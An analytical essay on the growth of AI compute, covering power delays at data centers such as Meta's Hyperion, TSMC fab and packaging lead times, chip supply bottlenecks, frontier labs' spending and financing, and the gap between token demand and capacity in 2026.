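The return to trend in 2028 now looks much less likely. The trend line reaches about 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year, well above the projection for Cedar Rapids, and Hyperion will have nothing running. Hyperion should have 2.8 million at the end of 2028, when the trend line would be at about 17 million. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch once expected to have 5 million H100-equivalents, has also slipped, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Unless a company finishes a huge site that Epoch has not found, growth in compute at a single site will slow.

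This would not by itself slow the growth of a company's total compute, since the company can build more sites of the same size. It matters more for training, because a run too large for one campus requires linking several. Epoch describes that as uncommon, though companies have linked campuses at smaller scales.

### Waiting for electricity

Meta's Hyperion data center supports the view that electricity is the tightest constraint on AI data centers, as Sevilla and colleagues predicted in 2024. A developer may face several waits for power, of very different lengths. A grid connection can take more than five years in the busiest markets. Hyperion's first gas plants are due four years after Meta broke ground. The one-gigawatt substation at the Abilene data center was still incomplete in September 2025 but looked complete in July 2026. xAI took a few months to set up mobile turbines. A company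 can pursue any of these power sources while it constructs the buildings, so the opening date depends on which job finishes last. At Hyperion that job is the power plants, but for Abilene's third building it was the interior work.

Hyperion's empty buildings are a modern example of the factory hall without machines, but they tie up only part of the project's money, because a company can put off buying chips until power is nearly available. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At these rates, Hyperion's nine buildings account for at most $13 billion of the $42 billion that Meta will have spent when they open. The larger loss is the computing that the chips could have done in the meantime.

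Developers pay to avoid the queue for power because idle servers lose value. If a gigawatt of servers worth $26 billion is on site waiting for power, and servers last five years, they lose about $430 million in value each month. With cooling, the site would need perhaps 1.3 GW, which costs $57 million a month at an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour. The owner could pay double that price for seven months to start one month sooner and still come out ahead. This is a rough estimate of the "speed premium" from the 2026 analysis of ways to power data centers.

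A data center can start with on-site generation and add grid power later. Abilene planned to start on gas from its own plant and add grid power as the site grew, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. By spring 2026 it was using both, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Batteries, such as those at Colossus 2, help with sudden swings in demand but cannot replace a missing power plant. A data center could also ask for a smaller grid connection and cut its use when the grid is busiest. Epoch estimates that these sites use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, which may leave some room for this, but the owner would have to leave chips idle at those hours.

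The power problem has delayed particular sites more than it has stopped construction. In late November 2026, the 99 data centers in Epoch's database together had about 20 GW of facility power, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. But on-site power shortens the wait only while developers can get the equipment. If enough of them order turbines to avoid the grid, they will have to queue for turbines instead, much as Kydland and Prescott expected firms to queue for suppliers in a boom.

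## Chip factories and the growth of total compute since 2024

Chip production has its own series of delays, separate from those of data centers. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon send their chip designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production can grow only as fast as its slowest step allows.

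### From a decision to a working chip

To add a fab, TSMC builds the shell, the building with its clean rooms, and orders tools during construction. The most important tools are the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. Engineers then install the tools, run test wafers and raise the yield, the share of chips that work. After that, the fab can produce logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

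To turn a logic die into an AI chip, TSMC has to combine it with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in their own fabs. This step is called advanced packaging, and for AI chips TSMC mostly uses a method called CoWoS. The finished chip then goes into a server, and the server into a data center.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Constructing a new American fab | 2.5 to 3 years |
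| Waiting for lithography machines | 12 to 18 months |
| From the first tools to volume production | 9 to 12 months |
| From logic die to shipped chip | About 16 weeks |
| From packaging to shipped chip | About 8 of those 16 weeks |
| Installation at the data center | A few weeks to 3 months |

The times for construction and lithography machines come from Edelman and Ho (2025), and the time from tools to production comes from TSMC's schedule for its second Arizona fab. Epoch AI estimated the two production lags. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Once a fab is producing dies, the chips can be in use in four to seven months, and nearly all the delay comes before die production begins.

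In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a much longer figure, saying that A14, a generation of chips due in 2028, takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". He was counting from the start of the technology's development, so TSMC must have begun between 2021 and 2023, before the AI boom or in its first year. But TSMC develops each generation while it sells the previous one, and has started volume production of a new one about every three years. As in the 1982 model, a delay of constant length does not slow growth.

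Reaching full output also takes time after volume production starts. TSMC's 2-nanometer generation entered high-volume manufacturing at the end of 2025. It accounted for 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States. Its first Arizona fab began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. The time from announcement to production was about four and a half years, consistent with Edelman and Ho's estimate of four to five years for a new cutting-edge fab.

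The second fab's building was finished by April 2026. TSMC was moving in tools by October and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call. That leaves at least 14 months between finishing the building and making chips in volume. TSMC originally planned to open the fab in 2028 but brought the date forward after American customers pressed it to hurry. Demand can therefore shorten a lead time, but here it saved at most about a year and a half and possibly only a few months.

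| Arizona fab | Latest reported stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second | Tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | Under construction, tools due September 2027 | Around summer 2028 (estimate) |
| Fourth | Site preparation | No date |
| Fifth | Construction began December 4, 2026 | No date |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the third and fourth fabs. The estimate assumes that the third fab will take as long as the second to go from tool installation to production. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) covers the newest site.

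Like Crusoe and Meta with their data centers, TSMC starts building new fabs before earlier ones open, but it has kept the option of slowing down. In July it added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. When an analyst asked for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market. Edelman and Ho expected investors to keep this kind of flexibility when very large sums were involved.

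In Taiwan, TSMC can expand much faster. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, with volume production due 14 to 21 months later, in the first half of 2028. TSMC probably decided to build it some time before telling investors, and the site is part of a cluster of fabs that already has staff and suppliers. Even so, the schedule looks closer to the two years Edelman and Ho give for upgrading a fab than to the four to five they give for building a new one. If TSMC keeps to it, this counts against the steepest part of their table.

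### What limits chip output

In March 2026, Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory had been the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. It estimated how much of each component Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had needed from the number of chips they sold, adjusting for inventories where it could. The four companies used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies.

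The evidence is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch compared demand for packaging with estimated capacity, so a share above 90 percent means the lines were nearly full. For HBM, it used total sales instead of capacity. AI chips would dominate those sales even if memory makers had capacity to spare, because HBM is made largely for AI chips. Other evidence still suggests a memory shortage. In December 2025, an executive vice president at Micron called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry.

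AI companies had to compete with makers of phones and ordinary computers for the other 88 percent of logic dies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic, packaging and HBM as all in tight supply since 2023. But an AI company could outbid a phone maker for logic wafers, whereas for packaging there were almost no buyers outside AI to outbid.

Packaging capacity still grew quickly. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, so average capacity in 2025 was about twice that of 2024. The compute added worldwide rose by a factor of 2.7, and more powerful chips probably account for much of the difference.

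By April 2026, the supply of logic chips had become a limit too. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a generation of chips once it reaches a target. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was departing from this practice, mainly because of AI, and adding 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It was also converting 5-nanometer tools to add 3-nanometer capacity without a new building. Supply was still "very tight". Chipmaking equipment may become the next limit. In July, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion, but by October he described equipment supply as tight.

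Epoch's component estimates stop at the end of 2025, so it is hard to say which shortage is now the worst, but the direction of change supports Edelman and Ho. Packaging lines can double within a year, while fabs take at least two years to build. As the industry uses up the capacity it can expand quickly, it depends more on capacity that takes longer to expand.

### Growth in the world's compute

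The compute in the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock, which is the compute in all the chips sold so far, has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The stock's growth rate will fall even if sales keep growing at their current rate. The stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, three times the level of a year earlier, so companies added about 13 million that year. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, they will reach 33 million in 2026, and the stock will grow 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027.

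The drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth is weak evidence about lead times, because companies were rushing to buy chips in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT, and growth that fast was very unlikely to last. A slowdown since 2024 would be better evidence. Epoch finds some signs of one, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had not booked any sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

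A new chip generation can change these figures a great deal. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined compute of each quarter's shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Several more quarters of data, with Rubin included, are needed to tell whether production is slowing.

### How labs outgrow the total

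In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Edelman and Ho's 2.2 times a year for OpenAI was also a spending figure, so the comparison is fair. If OpenAI had taken each step only after the last, as in the strict version of their forecast, growth would already have slowed to about 2 times a year, but it has sped up. This is the clearest evidence so far against an early slowdown, although part of the extra spending went on higher prices. If OpenAI's whole bill had risen with the 30 percent increase in chip rents that Epoch reported in May, three times the spending would have bought only 2.3 times as much of the same compute. That estimate is surely too low, since newer chips do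 more per dollar.

OpenAI's actual capacity grew faster still through 2025. Its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In the May 2026 Epoch newsletter, Josh You converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly fourfold growth a year.

Growth this fast requires a rising share of the world's compute. Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. As an illustration, he supposes that the two have 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Their compute then grows 33 percent faster than the total, and after t years their share is:

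20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent in five. The last column below follows from the same assumptions.

| Year | Share of all compute at year's end | Share of that year's new compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year, the two labs would need 126 percent of the new compute, which is possible only if they also take over chips already in use. Anthropic has done this once, by renting all of xAI's Colossus 1. But compute would become scarce well before the sixth year, because everyone else's would grow by only 28 percent in the fifth. If Google, Meta and xAI expand their own labs just as fast, demand will exceed the new compute sooner.

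Josh You calculates that once the labs depend on new production to expand, fourfold growth would require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year. He doubts that anyone could keep more than doubling spending each year unless AI dramatically sped up economic growth. He doesn't expect a sudden halt, though, because even constant spending would keep adding to the total stock of compute.

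The fast growth of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't show whether longer lead times will slow the growth of total compute, because the two companies could keep growing for several years while total production slowed.

### Paying before the returns arrive

The 2025 forecast assumes that investors wait for returns, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a case in which they did not. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

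About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google TPU systems that need more than a gigawatt of power. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. About $15.2 billion more pays for five data centers, and Google provides similar support for that debt. The lenders for the TPU systems provide the money in about 16 stages, each of which depends on the delivery of equipment and not on what the previous equipment has earned.

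Lenders still charged more for risk. The largest group with Broadcom's protection accepted 5.75 percent interest, while those who lent the last $4.5 billion without it wanted 8.5 percent, partly because they are repaid later. Most of the money was therefore lent because suppliers with long track records, who profit from the sale, agreed to carry much of the risk. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way through 2028, and Epoch expects lenders to judge the later deals partly by how the early ones perform. Some lenders may then wait for results again before they lend.

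Anthropic has since committed to much more. In April 2026 alone, it signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, according to Epoch AI. The extra capacity from Amazon and Google will arrive over several years. Anthropic signed these contracts while most of the $50 billion project was still unfinished, so it cannot have been waiting to see what that project earned.

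Anthropic had been one of the more cautious labs. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was spending somewhat less than some rivals, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. By May it had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Epoch AI says the price may include a large premium. In Majd and Pindyck's terms, Anthropic had underestimated the profit it would lose by waiting.

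Funding could still run short. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings to keep expanding. TSMC is also wary, and has sent its own staff to check on construction and power at American data centers. So far the evidence weighs against the premise that investors wait, but nobody has tested it on the trillion-dollar investments where Edelman and Ho expect it to matter most.

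### Demand and prices in 2026

Demand for AI output appears to be growing faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) measures both in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. It estimates capacity by calculating how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6, and checks the calculation against 111 real tests. At the end of 2025, these chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, with the low figure applying to very long requests, such as those of coding agents. Capacity was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

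Demand was perhaps 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year. This range overlaps with the range for capacity, so the estimate doesn't prove that there was already a shortage, but at those growth rates the ratio of demand to capacity rises almost threefold every year. The demand figures are rough, based partly on the tokens Google processes and partly on how many tokens would be used if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple. Epoch also does not know how large the models processing these tokens are, and a small model needs far less compute per token.

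The gap is smaller in newer estimates, but it remains. In November, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. Companies can therefore serve many more requests than the growth in compute alone would allow.

Prices are more direct evidence of the shortage. By May 2026, renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30 percent more than at the start of the year, although the rent for a given chip normally falls as better ones arrive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of computing is falling steeply as chips and software improve. Rents can rise at the same time because each hour on a chip now yields more. Usage has grown even faster, and the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 was not enough to meet demand. The shortage has spread beyond AI because the companies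 that make HBM also supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and the price of that memory rose in 2025.

Higher prices are consistent with the argument about lead times, because if suppliers could expand at once, a rise in demand would bring more chips instead of higher rents. But prices would also have risen if demand had grown faster than anyone planned for, even if lead times had not lengthened. Higher prices also give manufacturers a reason to build. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it is building 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The fab it announced for Tainan in October, when customers were already short of chips, will not reach volume production until 2028.
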